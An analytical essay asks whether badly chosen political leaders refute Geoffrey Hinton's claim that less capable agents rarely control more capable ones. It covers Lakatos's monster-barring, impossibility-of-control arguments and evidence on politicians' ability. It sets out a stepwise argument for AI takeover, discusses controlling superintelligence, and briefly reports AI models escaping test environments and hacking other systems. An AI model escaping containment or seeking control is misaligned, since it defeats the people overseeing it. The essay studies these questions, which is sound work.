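# Do badly chosen political leaders disprove the claim that less capable agents are never given control?

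## The claim about control and the reply from politics

A common argument about advanced AI starts from the claim that less capable agents do not stay in control of more capable ones. If that is right, humans should not expect to stay in charge of machines that surpass them. Democratic politics looks like a counterexample. Suppose one candidate for head of government has spent twenty years working on budgets and treaties, and answers questions accurately but at tedious length. The other knows far less about governing but is warm, funny and good on television, and wins the election. Within weeks, the winner is giving orders to epidemiologists about an outbreak and to generals about a border. They carry out the orders even though they know much more about these subjects than the winner does.

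Whether a case like this disproves the claim depends largely on what we mean by control and which people in the story we compare.

### Hinton's question

The claim is well known today because of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024 for his work on neural networks (computer systems that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules). In an interview in Stockholm on 6 December 2024, published by the Nobel Prize organisation as *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he said that we know of few cases in which less intelligent things control more intelligent ones. The only good example he could offer was a baby controlling its mother. He told the BBC the same month that people had never before had to deal with things more intelligent than themselves (Macao News, 2024).

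By then Hinton had been making the argument for a year and a half. In *The godfather of AI*, Lazarus (2023) describes visiting him in London on the day in May 2023 when the *New York Times* announced that he was leaving Google. Hinton asked Lazarus to think of a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one. Lazarus managed only some embarrassed "ums", and Hinton offered the one case he knew, a mother controlled by her baby.

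Hinton's wording varied even in that first week. He told the radio programme *The World* that there were "very few examples", according to the Deseret News. He told the *Guardian* that he did not know of any, a remark that Royle (2023), in *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*, relayed along with the suggestion to imagine something that exceeds us in intelligence by as much as we exceed a frog. A single good counterexample refutes the claim that there are none but hardly weakens the claim that there are very few, so anyone answering Hinton has to decide which claim to address.

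In August 2025 he proposed copying the exception. At Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, he called the mother and her baby "the only model we have" of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent, and urged companies to build something like a maternal instinct into their systems (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Although the example was older, the proposal was new, and that December he told Zhao (2025) that he had held this view for only a few months.

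Over time Hinton has also added the word "much" to the claim. He asked the British radio station LBC how many examples anyone knew of more intelligent things under the control of "much less intelligent things", and Mindplex's *AI could be already conscious, says Geoffrey Hinton* reports him using the same phrase. On a 2026 podcast he put the question to the host, Alex Kantrowitz, again with "much" on both sides of the comparison. Kantrowitz answered "Zero" (*Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*). In Toronto in November 2026 Hinton went back to saying that there are not many examples in nature. He compared human supervision of a far more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult" (Field, 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*). With "much" included, the claim is about wide gaps in intelligence, so examples of one adult human taking orders from another may not bear on it.

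Hinton credits the worry to Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science. In the Stockholm interview, he paraphrased Turing as holding that once machines get smarter than us "we're finished", but added that Turing doesn't put it like that. In a talk of about 1951, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872.

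Turing did predict a loss of control, but he did not state Hinton's general rule. He based his prediction on particular facts about machines, not on a survey of who controls whom. In a second talk, which the BBC broadcast in May 1951, he allowed that people might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", though they would still feel greatly humbled. Historians disagree about how much of this Turing meant as a joke. Either way, the argument from missing examples, which is the part that politics might refute, seems to be Hinton's.

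The claim matters for AI because of what it implies about superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds humans at nearly every intellectual task. No such system exists yet, but Hinton now thinks it is closer than he ever believed. If less capable agents do not keep control of more capable ones, humans will not control a superintelligence unless someone deliberately brings that about. Hinton also argues that a smart system will adopt survival and control as sub-goals whatever its main goal is, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that continues to exist and has more power. In August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, he said that people would not keep control by "just outthinking them" (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). But in the Stockholm interview he called both people who are sure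 of a takeover and people who are sure that all will be well "crazy". In November 2026 he told Kennedy (2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*) that there was a significant chance of AI exterminating humanity, and that people could still do a lot to prevent it.

### Control, delegation and the baby

An *agent* here is anything that chooses actions to pursue aims, such as a person, a company, or an AI system that books flights for its user. Being intelligent does not make something an agent. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, wants to build what he calls Scientist AI, which would make predictions and give advice but do nothing on its own. Hinton counts this as a second route to safety, because control is of no use to a system without aims.

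*Capability* is how well an agent can do a specific task. A surgeon is more capable than her patient at removing an appendix but may be much less capable at repairing a car. Hinton talks about intelligence in general, which is natural when thinking about frogs and superintelligences. The general term is misleading for politicians, because a person can be outstanding at winning votes and poor at making policy.

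*Control* is the power to decide what is done and to have that decision prevail when others disagree. Something can affect us without controlling us, as Hinton pointed out to Lazarus using the example of Covid. He said the virus is "not in charge", because it makes no decisions about what should happen. Covid is therefore not a counterexample to the claim that less capable agents are never given control, even though it has virtually no intelligence and upended billions of lives.

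When one agent has another act on its behalf, the first is the *principal* and the second the *delegate*. (Economists call the delegate the "agent", which is where the name "principal-agent theory" comes from.) A principal can either *delegate a task* or *give control*, and the difference is whose decision stands when the two disagree. Someone who hires an electrician to rewire a kitchen is delegating a task. The electrician knows far more about wiring and may disagree about where the sockets should go, but the customer decides and can hire someone else if the electrician refuses. Two neighbours who agree to let an arbitrator settle a quarrel over a fence, and to accept any ruling, are giving control. The arbitrator now has the final say about the fence, and neither neighbour can take it back after an unwelcome ruling. A principal can give control for a time, as with a trustee who manages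 an inheritance until the heir turns twenty-five, or permanently, as when someone sells a house.

Hinton draws nearly the same line. He would rather have companies build AI mothers than AI assistants, since people can dismiss an assistant but not their own mother (reported in Boran, 2026, *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*). This is hard to square with his own exception, the baby who controls its mother. A baby cannot dismiss its mother or overrule her about bedtime or vaccinations, so it seems to have a great deal of influence over her but not control. Hinton describes a baby in a highchair who drops a spoon, watches his mother pick it up, and drops it again, but the mother can take the spoon away. By the definition above she has control, and she uses it largely for the baby's benefit. Read this way, Hinton is proposing that humans give up control to an AI that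 cares about them, rather than stay in charge.

His explanation of why the arrangement works is more useful than his label for it. He says that mothers can't stand the sound of their baby crying and care a lot about its welfare, and that it took a lot of evolution to make them this way. The baby gets its way because the mother, who is stronger, wants it to. He also says that mother and baby do not differ much in intelligence. Since a baby cannot talk, he is presumably comparing kinds of brain rather than current abilities, and means that a human infant is much closer to a human adult than a human adult would be to a superintelligence.

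Critics have attacked the proposal more than the example. Boran calls the metaphor sexist because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural to women. She also cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who points out that maternal care in humans depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. Thagard's point bears on whether anyone could build an AI with maternal care, but it doesn't weaken the human example. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* objects that, by Hinton's own account, any reasoning system will conclude that it should preserve itself, whereas care for humans would be a preference instilled by training, so self-preservation wins when the two conflict. This seems too quick, because in Hinton's argument survival is a means to the system's goals. If its main goal were human welfare, the system would have no reason to preserve itself when doing so conflicted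 with that goal. The hard part is getting the main goal right, and Hinton complains that almost no resources go into that.

Less capable agents can also willingly give control to more capable ones. Hinton imagines a group of three-year-olds who are in charge and an adult who wants to talk them out of it. In the Mindplex piece, he says this would not be very difficult, and in Boran's account the adult does it with sweets.

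### Two relations inside the reply

The strongest simple version of the reply from politics is that every democracy provides what Hinton asks for, examples of the less capable controlling the more capable. Voters regularly pass over the more competent candidate and choose on rhetoric, likeability or party loyalty. The winner then directs people who are far better at almost everything the office deals with, and those people mostly comply. Scientists close a research programme they believe in because a minister has cancelled it. Generals, who control the weapons, withdraw from positions they would have held. This obedience did not require a specially evolved instinct, and it affects some of the largest decisions that humans make. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has made a similar comparison about AI, likening our future position to that of politicians whose staff are smarter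 than they are.

The reply contains two relations, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

In the first case, the voters are the principal and the leader is their delegate. The voters cannot overrule the leader's decisions during the term, though they can refuse to re-elect the leader, so they do give up control for a time. It is less clear that they give it to someone less capable than themselves. The voters in the example chose the weaker of two candidates, but a mediocre politician may still know more about running a government than most of the electorate. To find the kind of example Hinton wants, one has to look at the loser, or at the voters who understand policy better than the winner, since they too now live under the winner's decisions.

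In the second relation, the leader is the principal and directs experts, who carry out tasks as delegates. Each expert is clearly more capable than the leader in their own field, as virologists are in virology. This is the kind of case Hinton asked for, in which the less capable party gives the orders and the more capable party follows them. But the virologists did not give the leader that control, except through a handful of votes among millions. The leader was already in office, backed by an election, the law and a great many other people.

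Evidence can therefore weaken one half of the reply without affecting the other. If elected leaders turned out to be quite able on average, that would weaken the claim that voters hand power to the incompetent, but an able leader still gives orders to specialists who know more. If senior officials turned out to be quietly steering most leaders towards decisions the officials had already made, the experts would be less under control than they look, but it would still be true that the voters picked the worse candidate.

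Another problem for the reply is that the likeable candidate won by persuading millions of people. Persuasion is a capability, and the winner may have been the most capable person in the race at it. It is also one of the abilities that Hinton fears most in machines. He told the *Guardian* in 2023 that cutting them off from the internet would not be enough, because "as long as they're talking to us, they can make us do things".

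## What the claim says exactly and what would refute it

Suppose a woman who has built up a chain of bakeries wants to retire. Her daughter has kept the accounts for ten years and understands the business. Her son is charming but bad with money. The mother gives her son the final say over the firm. The daughter stays on and carries out decisions that she can see will lose money.

Badly chosen political leaders may or may not be a counterexample to the claim that less capable agents are never given control, because people who repeat Hinton's question could mean at least five different things by it.

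| Version | Wording | A counterexample must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict claim | Nobody ever gives a less capable agent control over a more capable one | One case in which somebody did, for whatever reason |
| Rational-agent claim | An agent that reasons well about its own aims never gives control to a less capable one | One case in which the giver reasoned well and still chose the less capable recipient |
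| Lasting-control claim | A less capable agent may receive control but cannot keep it against the will of a more capable one | One case in which the more capable agent wanted to end the arrangement and, over a long period, could not |
| Large-gap claim | Control by the less capable fails once the difference in capability is very large, as between species | One case with a very large difference in which the less capable agent stayed in control |
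| Rarity claim | Less capable agents seldom control more capable ones | A count in which they often do |

The bakery example shows that the strict claim is false. The mother gave her son control of the firm, although her daughter is better at running it.

To test the lasting-control claim, we would have to know what happened next. If the daughter wins over the other shareholders and removes her brother within a year, the case fits the claim. If she spends twenty years trying and fails, the case refutes it. If she never minds taking his orders, the case doesn't test the claim, which covers only control that the more capable party wants to end. Anyone defending the claim should also specify how long "lasting" is before looking at cases, because twenty years is a long time to control a bakery, but people who worry about AI usually have in mind the rest of human history.

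No election result could be a direct counterexample to the large-gap claim. The siblings are very close in ability compared with a person and a frog, which was Hinton's comparison, and so are the dullest president and the cleverest physicist. But there is little direct support for the claim either. Its defenders tend to point to other animals. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) quotes a typical remark, that humans control tigers because we are smarter and not because we are stronger. In nearly all such pairs the cleverer side is human, so the thousands of animals that humans dominate are closer to one observation than to thousands.

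To call something rare, one needs to know how many cases there were and how many opportunities. Hinton names one case, the baby, and doesn't say how many pairs of agents he considered. If differences as small as those between siblings count, there are probably millions of cases, since many people have a boss who is worse at the work than they are. If only differences between species count, there are few cases but also few opportunities, since no member of another species has ever been a candidate for office. The count also depends on the unit, since a plantation where one owner enslaved a hundred people could be one case or a hundred.

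### Mistakes

The bakery example counts against the strict claim even if the mother made a mistake, because the claim is about what happens, and mistaken choices do happen. Similarly, someone who accidentally locks their keys in the car is still a counterexample to the claim that nobody ever does.

A mistake is not evidence against the rational-agent claim, because that claim is about what agents do when they reason well. If the mother misread the accounts and thought her son was the better manager, her choice is outside the claim's scope.

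But someone can reason well and still be wrong. Suppose the son had shown his mother forged accounts. She may then have reasoned well from false information, but she still gave control to the less capable child, so the rational-agent claim as worded in the table fails. A defender can reasonably reply that the claim was only meant to cover agents who know which candidate is weaker. Adding the word "knowingly" weakens the claim only slightly, and anyone can check whether the accounts were forged.

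Now suppose the mother knew exactly how bad her son was with money, but chose him because the daughter planned to sell the firm to a competitor and she wanted it to stay in the family. Given that aim, it is hard to find an error in her choice. A defender who still calls it a mistake needs evidence apart from the choice itself, such as a false belief, or regret once she learned the facts. If the only evidence that she reasoned badly is that she picked the weaker candidate, the claim reduces to "agents who never give control to less capable agents never give control to less capable agents", which is true but which no observation could refute. For voters, there is separate evidence about errors, such as how much they know about the candidates, so we can check whether their choice was a mistake.

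### Monster-barring

In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) describes this kind of escape in mathematics. He imagines a teacher and a class discussing a conjecture about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids. The conjecture is that the number of corners (V) minus the number of edges (E) plus the number of faces (F) always equals 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

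The teacher offers a proof by the French mathematician Cauchy. We imagine the solid is hollow and made of thin rubber, cut out one face, and stretch the rest flat. If the conjecture is right, the sum for this flat network is 1, since one face is missing. We then draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the sum doesn't change. Next we remove the triangles one at a time, in an order that keeps the sum the same, until only one remains. For that triangle the sum is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, as required.

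A pupil called Alpha then brings in a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which the sum is 4. Another pupil wants to scrap the conjecture at once, because a single counterexample refutes it "as effectively as ten". But a third, Delta, calls the hollow cube a monster, denies that it is a polyhedron, and proposes a definition of "polyhedron" that excludes it. Alpha finds a solid that meets the new definition and still breaks the rule, and Delta changes the definition again. Eventually Alpha asks why Delta doesn't just define a polyhedron as a solid for which V − E + F = 2. Nobody could then refute the conjecture, and there would be nothing left to investigate.

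The teacher calls Delta's method *monster-barring* and objects that the redefinitions are "sometimes deft but always ad hoc". Someone who calls every awkward choice of leader a mistake is doing the same thing, redefining "reasons well" to exclude counterexamples as Delta redefined "polyhedron".

Lakatos thought that some ways of narrowing a claim are legitimate. The next instalment, *Proofs and Refutations (II)* (Lakatos, 1963), introduces a pupil called Beta, who accepts that the general conjecture is false and asks which solids it holds for. Beta excludes solids with cavities, and then solids with tunnels, each time after somebody has produced one. The teacher prefers this to monster-barring but points out that Beta cannot know whether the list of exceptions is complete. Beta then restricts the conjecture to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. That may exclude too much, since the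 rule also holds for many solids with dents.

The teacher's own method is to look for the step in the proof that the counterexample breaks. A solid shaped like a picture frame can't be stretched flat after one face is cut out, so the teacher limits the rule to solids that can. This condition comes from the original reason for believing the rule, and we can check it without calculating V − E + F. The new rule can still fail. Alpha breaks it with a small cube sitting on top of a larger one, for which V − E + F is 3, and the teacher has to find another faulty step.

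Even honest narrowing weakens the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that each restriction leaves a conjecture with less content, until "an empty tautology threatens".

This suggests that a restriction on a claim about control is legitimate if it follows from the reason for believing the claim, and if we can tell whether a case meets it without looking at who ended up in control. Hinton's addition of the word "much" mostly passes this test. The reason for thinking that more capable agents escape control is that they can outwit whoever holds it, and outwitting someone presumably gets easier as the gap in intelligence grows. We can also measure that gap separately, if roughly. But Hinton has not supplied a threshold. If "much less intelligent" only means "less intelligent than in whatever case you have just brought up", then the word excludes counterexamples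 in the same way as Delta's definitions. Limiting the claim to control that lasts seems fine for a similar reason, because outwitting people can take time.

In his later work on science, Lakatos asked whether the changes people make to a failing theory lead to new predictions that come true, or only explain the failures away. His example of explaining failures away, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was Marxism, whose defenders had a theory to account for each failed prediction, "cooked up after the event". Someone who blames mistakes for the choice of weak leaders could do better by making predictions in advance, such as that people who favour a weak candidate will switch when they see accurate information about competence. If they don't switch, that is evidence against the explanation.

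### Control given, taken, inherited and kept

The strict and rational-agent claims are about giving control, but agents can also take control, as in a coup, or inherit it under a rule that others made long before. Keeping control is a separate matter from how an agent got it. Many proposed answers to Hinton's question are good examples of one of these cases but not of another.

*‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot* (Withers and Burt, 2025), published as letters to the *Guardian*, offers two sets of counterexamples to Hinton's claim. George Burt's were slavery and political oppression, and he argued that differences in intelligence between oppressors and oppressed are irrelevant to how well these institutions work.

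Captors took control of enslaved people without being given it by them, so slavery matters mainly as evidence about keeping control. A sale or a bequest did pass control from one owner to another, so it could add to the cases against the strict claim. Enslaved people were as intelligent as the people who held them, so in a great many cases the enslaver must have been the less capable of the two. Slavery still lasted for generations, even though the enslaved wanted to be free. This looks like a strong counterexample to the lasting-control claim, at least for differences in capability of the size that occur among humans.

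A defender could reply that no owner held anyone alone, because owners had courts and armed patrols behind them. That is correct, but if weapons and allies count as part of the owner's capability, then whoever is in control turns out to be the more capable party, which brings us back to Delta. It is better to compare the two groups. They did not differ in intelligence, so one population used superior force to hold down its equals. Burt's example therefore refutes the lasting-control claim for individuals but is much weaker evidence about groups, and a contest between humanity and AI systems might well be between groups.

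In the other letter, Rachel Withers argued that non-human things regulate human behaviour all the time, many of them "seemingly pretty dumb", and gave coronaviruses as an example. Hinton had already answered the Covid case in 2023 by saying that a virus makes no decisions. Requiring decisions isn't just a way to exclude viruses, because the worry about AI is that something else will choose what happens to us and get its way. If influence were enough for control, the weather would control us too. Withers still has a point, because people can lose mastery of their affairs without any agent taking charge of them.

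Henry VI inherited the English crown in 1422, when he was about nine months old. He had the recognised right to decide, but a council governed in his name, so this is not a case of a baby controlling a country. A fifteen-year-old king whose abler ministers obey him does control more capable people, but those ministers did not choose him. If anyone gave him control, it was the people who settled on hereditary succession, and they must have known that it would sometimes produce an incapable king. Whether such a king keeps control is a separate question, since some regents deposed the children they ruled for.

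Hinton's own example is a baby's influence over its mother. Even if we call that influence control, the mother largely wants to look after the baby, so the example is no evidence about control that a less capable agent keeps against the will of a more capable one.

A patient who refuses an operation has the final say, even though the surgeon who recommended it knows more about surgery. But the patient's control is only a veto over what happens to their own body, and they can't order the surgeon to perform an operation that she thinks is useless. It is also not obvious who is less capable. The surgeon is better at predicting what the operation will do, but the patient may be better at judging whether a few extra months of life are worth having if they are spent in hospital. If the task is to make that judgement, the patient could be the more capable agent, and then the case is not a counterexample.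 Anyone who proposes a counterexample should therefore name the task first.

### From the claim to loss of control

With its steps written out, the argument about AI goes roughly as follows:

1. People will build AI systems that far exceed humans at nearly every intellectual task, including planning and persuasion.
2. At least one of these systems will be an agent.
3. At some point it will want control that humans hold, either because its aims conflict with ours or because control helps with almost any aim.
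4. When a far more capable agent wants control that a less capable agent holds, the less capable agent does not keep it.
5. Therefore humans will lose control to an AI system.

Political examples bear only on premise 4, and one can reject the argument without them. Bengio, for example, is trying to avoid building the agent by planning an AI that predicts but does not act. The AI researchers Everitt and Hutter, whom Yampolskiy quotes, concede that controlling a more intelligent system may be nearly impossible if the gap is large and the system is trying to escape. But they add that the designers choose the system's goals, so it might be possible to build one that isn't trying to escape.

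Premise 4 combines the lasting-control claim with the large-gap claim. The strict claim could not replace it, even if true, because humans already have control and don't need anyone to give it to them. The rational-agent claim doesn't help much either. If agents that reason well never give control to less capable ones, an AI system in charge of the world would not hand control back to us, but it would first have to gain control. The claim also allows people who reason well to give control to more capable machines, which is a more obvious way for humans to lose it.

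The combined claim is narrower than either of its parts, so it is harder to refute. A counterexample would need a very large gap in capability, an agent on the less capable side, a more capable agent that wants to be free, and control that lasts anyway. None of the cases above meets all four conditions. Slavery involved no such gap, a virus is not an agent, and the mother is not trying to get free. There is also no such gap between a mediocre prime minister who serves four years and the cleverer officials below, and perhaps the officials don't mind the arrangement.

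So the reply from politics cannot refute the AI argument directly, but it might still weaken the argument. There is so little direct evidence about very large gaps in capability that people who believe premise 4 have to extrapolate from smaller ones. If more capable humans don't reliably end up in control of less capable humans, there is less of a trend to extrapolate.

Humans could also lose control without any conflict. Yampolskiy reprints a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, who murdered three people to publicize his manifesto against technology. Kaczynski thought that people would leave more and more decisions to machines because the results were better, until turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". He did not think that people would hand over power voluntarily or that machines would seize it. This separate argument does not assume that an AI system will want control, and neither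 elections nor slavery would count against it.

### Arguments that control is impossible

Some writers try to show, without using examples, that advanced AI can't be controlled. Yampolskiy distinguishes four types of control, which he illustrates with a self-driving car and its passenger. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately when told to, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without being told to, because it predicts that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

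Yampolskiy argues that none of these gives humans both safety and control with 100% certainty. He challenges explicit control with a paradox, in which a system ordered to "Disobey!" violates the order whether it obeys or disobeys. Under delegated control, the system is in charge instead of humans, and it may act on values that people alive today would reject. The two types in between trade some safety for some control and guarantee neither.

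The paradox is irrelevant here because it does not depend on a gap in capability. A private cannot obey the order "Disobey!" from a general, and a system far stupider than its user could not obey it either. The point about delegated control is sounder, but it is nearly true by definition, since someone who has given control away no longer has it.

Yampolskiy also draws on impossibility results from other fields. One result from control theory is that a regulator that learns about disturbances only through its own errors can never be perfect, because without errors it would receive no information. Thermostats are regulators of this kind and work well enough, but Yampolskiy argues that "well enough" is not sufficient when a failure could end humanity. This is a view about acceptable risk, and one can hold it whether or not one thinks less capable agents can control more capable ones. He also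 accepts that a system that trades some capability for control could be very beneficial and pose only limited risk.

Counterexamples can refute impossibility claims too. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argues that the claim that nobody can build a safe superintelligence covers every possible design, and "it only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier".

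Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, makes the boldest claim, that it is logically impossible for humans to control a superintelligence. Rudnick argues that anyone who limits what a superintelligence can do must be at least as intelligent as it is. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any human, so it would follow that no human can limit one.

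The argument depends on the premise that only an equal can limit a superintelligence. Rudnick considers a fungus, *Ophiocordyceps*, that invades an ant's muscles, makes the ant bite down on a leaf high in a tree, and then grows out of the ant's body. The fungus is less intelligent than the ant but limits it drastically. Rudnick therefore doesn't defend the premise for agents in general and restricts it to superintelligences, but there are no superintelligences to examine.

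Rudnick supports the claim by comparing control of a superintelligence to a game against AlphaZero, a chess program that no human can beat in a fair game. This game would cover everything, and its only rules would be the laws of physics. But chess players start with equal pieces, whereas humans would start as the system's designers and the owners of the computers it runs on. A poor player can beat a master who starts without most of his pieces. We don't know how large a head start humans would need against a superintelligence, and the comparison doesn't help us find out.

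Rudnick then considers two ways humans might succeed. They might give a system a goal while it is still at a human level, and the system might keep that goal as it became more intelligent. Or a superintelligence might consent to limits. In either case a less intelligent agent would have limited a superintelligence. Rudnick answers that this would not be *significant* control, which has to last as long as the system does. The system could withdraw its consent, and even a cosmic ray could alter its goal by flipping a bit in its memory.

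This is very close to monster-barring. The new condition has a decent rationale, since a safeguard against extinction is of little use if it may lapse. But the argument still fails, because a goal that *might* change could also stay the same. If a system happened to keep its goal for as long as it existed, humans would have limited it significantly by Rudnick's own definition, and one merely possible case of this kind is enough to refute a claim of logical impossibility.

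Other writers build the conclusion into the definition. Yampolskiy collects several such remarks, including one that describes superhuman intelligences as "by definition capable of escaping any artificial constraints". A locksmith can define a perfect lock as one that nobody can pick, but nothing follows from that about the lock on any actual door. Likewise, if a superintelligence is uncontrollable by definition, we still have to find out whether the systems that companies build will be superintelligences in that sense.

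## How capable elected leaders are and what voters choose them for

Whether an elected leader is less capable depends on the task and on who the leader is compared with. A new mayor might manage money worse than the candidate she beat and far worse than the town's accountant, but better than most people in her town.

The reply from politics depends on two of these comparisons. Voters passed over the better candidate only if the mayor is worse than her rival, and a less capable person is directing a more capable one only if the mayor is worse than the accountant. Complaints about stupid politicians usually compare them with ordinary people. That comparison matters less to the argument, but researchers can make it most precisely.

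### Politicians and ordinary people

Economists had reasons to expect politicians to be less able than average. Someone with a good career gives up more by entering politics, and a capable person can leave governing to others. Researchers long had trouble checking this because they had to infer ability from degrees and incomes, which depend partly on luck and family background.

Sweden's military records allow a more direct test. The country drafted its young men and assessed them over two days at about age 18. The written test covered problem solving and numerical, verbal and spatial reasoning, and recruits had reason to try hard because better results led to more rewarding postings. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, matched the scores of men born from 1951 to 1980 to the records of everyone who ran for municipal or national office between 1982 and 2010.

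Members of parliament scored about 0.84 standard deviations above the average Swedish man on the written test, and mayors scored 0.68 above. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.) If scores follow a bell curve, the MPs' average is higher than about 80% of Swedish men's scores, and the mayors' average is higher than about 75%. Mayors also scored 0.7 standard deviations above the average man in an interview with an army psychologist, who rated qualities such as emotional stability and social maturity.

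The draft covered only men, so to include women the researchers compared politicians' earnings outside full-time politics with those of people of the same age and education in the same line of work. On this measure MPs were 1.4 standard deviations above average, and women in high office were at least as far above average as men.

Family privilege does not fully explain the politicians' higher scores. Elected politicians outscored their own siblings on the written test by about 70% as much as they outscored the population, and their parents' incomes were distributed much like those of the country as a whole.

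Studies of other countries found similar results. *Inclusive Meritocracy* (Dahlgaard and Pedersen, 2024) used data on every candidate in Danish elections from 1990 to 2015. Its only measures of ability were education and earnings, but candidates were above the general population on both, and elected politicians were higher still. The paper also cites research which found that members of the US Congress in the mid-twentieth century had more education and higher incomes than their siblings, and that politicians in Nepal are above average in education and earning ability.

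Democracies were also around 20% more likely than autocracies to select highly educated leaders, according to Besley and Reynal-Querol's *Do democracies select more educated leaders?*, which covers more than 1,400 national leaders who held power between 1848 and 2004. This estimate allows for differences between countries and between years.

This evidence doesn't rule out an incompetent president. The test scores come from councillors, mayors and MPs in two or three rich countries with strong parties, and an average can hide some very weak individuals. The Swedish career ladder may also explain much of the result there. Of the MPs elected in 2010, 72% had won a seat on a municipal council for the same party at some point, so their colleagues had been able to watch them at work. A celebrity who wins a presidency in their first election hasn't been observed in office this way.

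### Winners and the candidates they beat

Swedish elections are weak evidence of whether voters pick the better candidate. Swedes vote mainly for a party's ranked list, so the parties largely decide which individuals get in. In Finland, voters must write down one candidate's number, and the parties nearly always list their candidates alphabetically, so the order doesn't show whom they prefer. A typical municipality has 76 candidates.

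Finland also tests its conscripts. *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection*, by Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues, compares the scores of men who won seats in six municipal elections with those of men who ran and lost. The table gives some of the averages, in standard deviations from the whole sample's average.

| What the test measured | Population | Losing candidates | Elected councillors |
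|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic reasoning | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Verbal reasoning | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Visuospatial reasoning | −0.04 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Wanting to lead | −0.01 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Dutifulness, including honesty | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The winners did better than the losers on every one of these measures, so Finnish voters do not prefer weak candidates. But the differences are small. Assuming bell curves, a randomly chosen councillor would have a better arithmetic score than a randomly chosen losing candidate only about 55% of the time. Real contests are not random pairings, but with a difference this small the weaker candidate must win very often. Voters therefore do regularly choose someone less able than the alternative, at least if ability means arithmetic and verbal reasoning.

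It is also unclear how much of the credit should go to the voters. Able candidates may run better campaigns, and Jokela and colleagues say that their data cannot separate what voters do from what parties and candidates do. Local elections are also unusual because many voters know their candidate personally. In a survey after the 2017 election, about half of the respondents said they did, which hardly anybody could say about a prime minister. Still, the sample of Finnish MPs scored higher than the local politicians, so there is no sign that selection gets worse when voters have to judge strangers.

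More competition for seats does not obviously lead to more capable politicians. A reform that took effect in 2007 merged 239 of Denmark's 271 municipalities into 66, cutting the number of council seats by almost half while the population stayed the same. Dahlgaard and Pedersen compared the merged municipalities with those left unmerged and found no robust change in the ability of the people elected. They could reproduce the improvement found in an earlier unpublished study, but it did not hold up under other reasonable analyses.

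### Whether ability makes for better government

Someone who scored well at 18 is not necessarily good at governing at 50. Most research on whether able politicians govern better measures ability by education, and the results conflict.

Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2011), in *Do Educated Leaders Matter?*, examined more than 1,000 political leaders from 1875 to 2004. Countries that are about to prosper may be more likely to choose educated leaders, which would distort a simple comparison of growth under educated and uneducated leaders. To avoid this problem, they used cases in which a leader left office through natural death or terminal illness, since the timing of an illness has little to do with the economy. They concluded that leaders affect growth and that growth is higher under more educated ones.

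Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu disputed this in *What Good Is a College Degree?* (2016). They looked at national leaders, at close elections to the US Congress, and at Brazilian mayors whose accounts the government had audited at random. Politicians with degrees did not preside over more prosperous countries or pass more bills, and they were no less likely to be corrupt.

This is good evidence against using a degree as a test of fitness for office. It is weaker evidence that ability doesn't matter, because a degree is a poor measure of ability. Among Swedish men, Dal Bó and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 between years of schooling and the written test, and of only 0.30 between schooling and the psychologists' leadership ratings. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rise together, and 0 that they are unrelated.)

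Finnish councils provide a better test, because a handful of votes decides many of their seats. Which of two nearly tied candidates wins is close to chance, so researchers can compare councils where the more capable candidate narrowly won with councils where that candidate narrowly lost. Meriläinen (2022), in *Political Selection and Economic Policy*, defined competent politicians as those who earned more than otherwise similar politicians. Electing more of them improved municipal finances without shrinking the public sector. Jokela and colleagues used the same method with the army's scores and found that electing more people who scored high on wanting to lead also improved the finances. The estimates for reasoning ability pointed in the same direction but were too imprecise to rule out chance.

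So ability probably matters to the job, at least for keeping a town solvent. But the trait with the clearest effect was a desire to lead people, which is quite different from what Hinton means by intelligence.

### Leaders and the experts below them

Politicians compare less well with experts, even on general tests. Doctors had the highest written scores of the Swedish groups that Dal Bó and colleagues compared. Lawyers and academic social scientists also outscored mayors, who scored the same as the chief executives of companies with 25 to 250 employees. The order was different in the leadership interview, where academic economists and political scientists had some of the lowest ratings.

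The gap is much wider in specialist knowledge, which such tests do not measure. No prime minister knows both as much about epidemiology as the chief epidemiologist and as much about tax law as the head of the tax office. Even the most capable leader therefore spends most days giving orders to people who know more about the subject.

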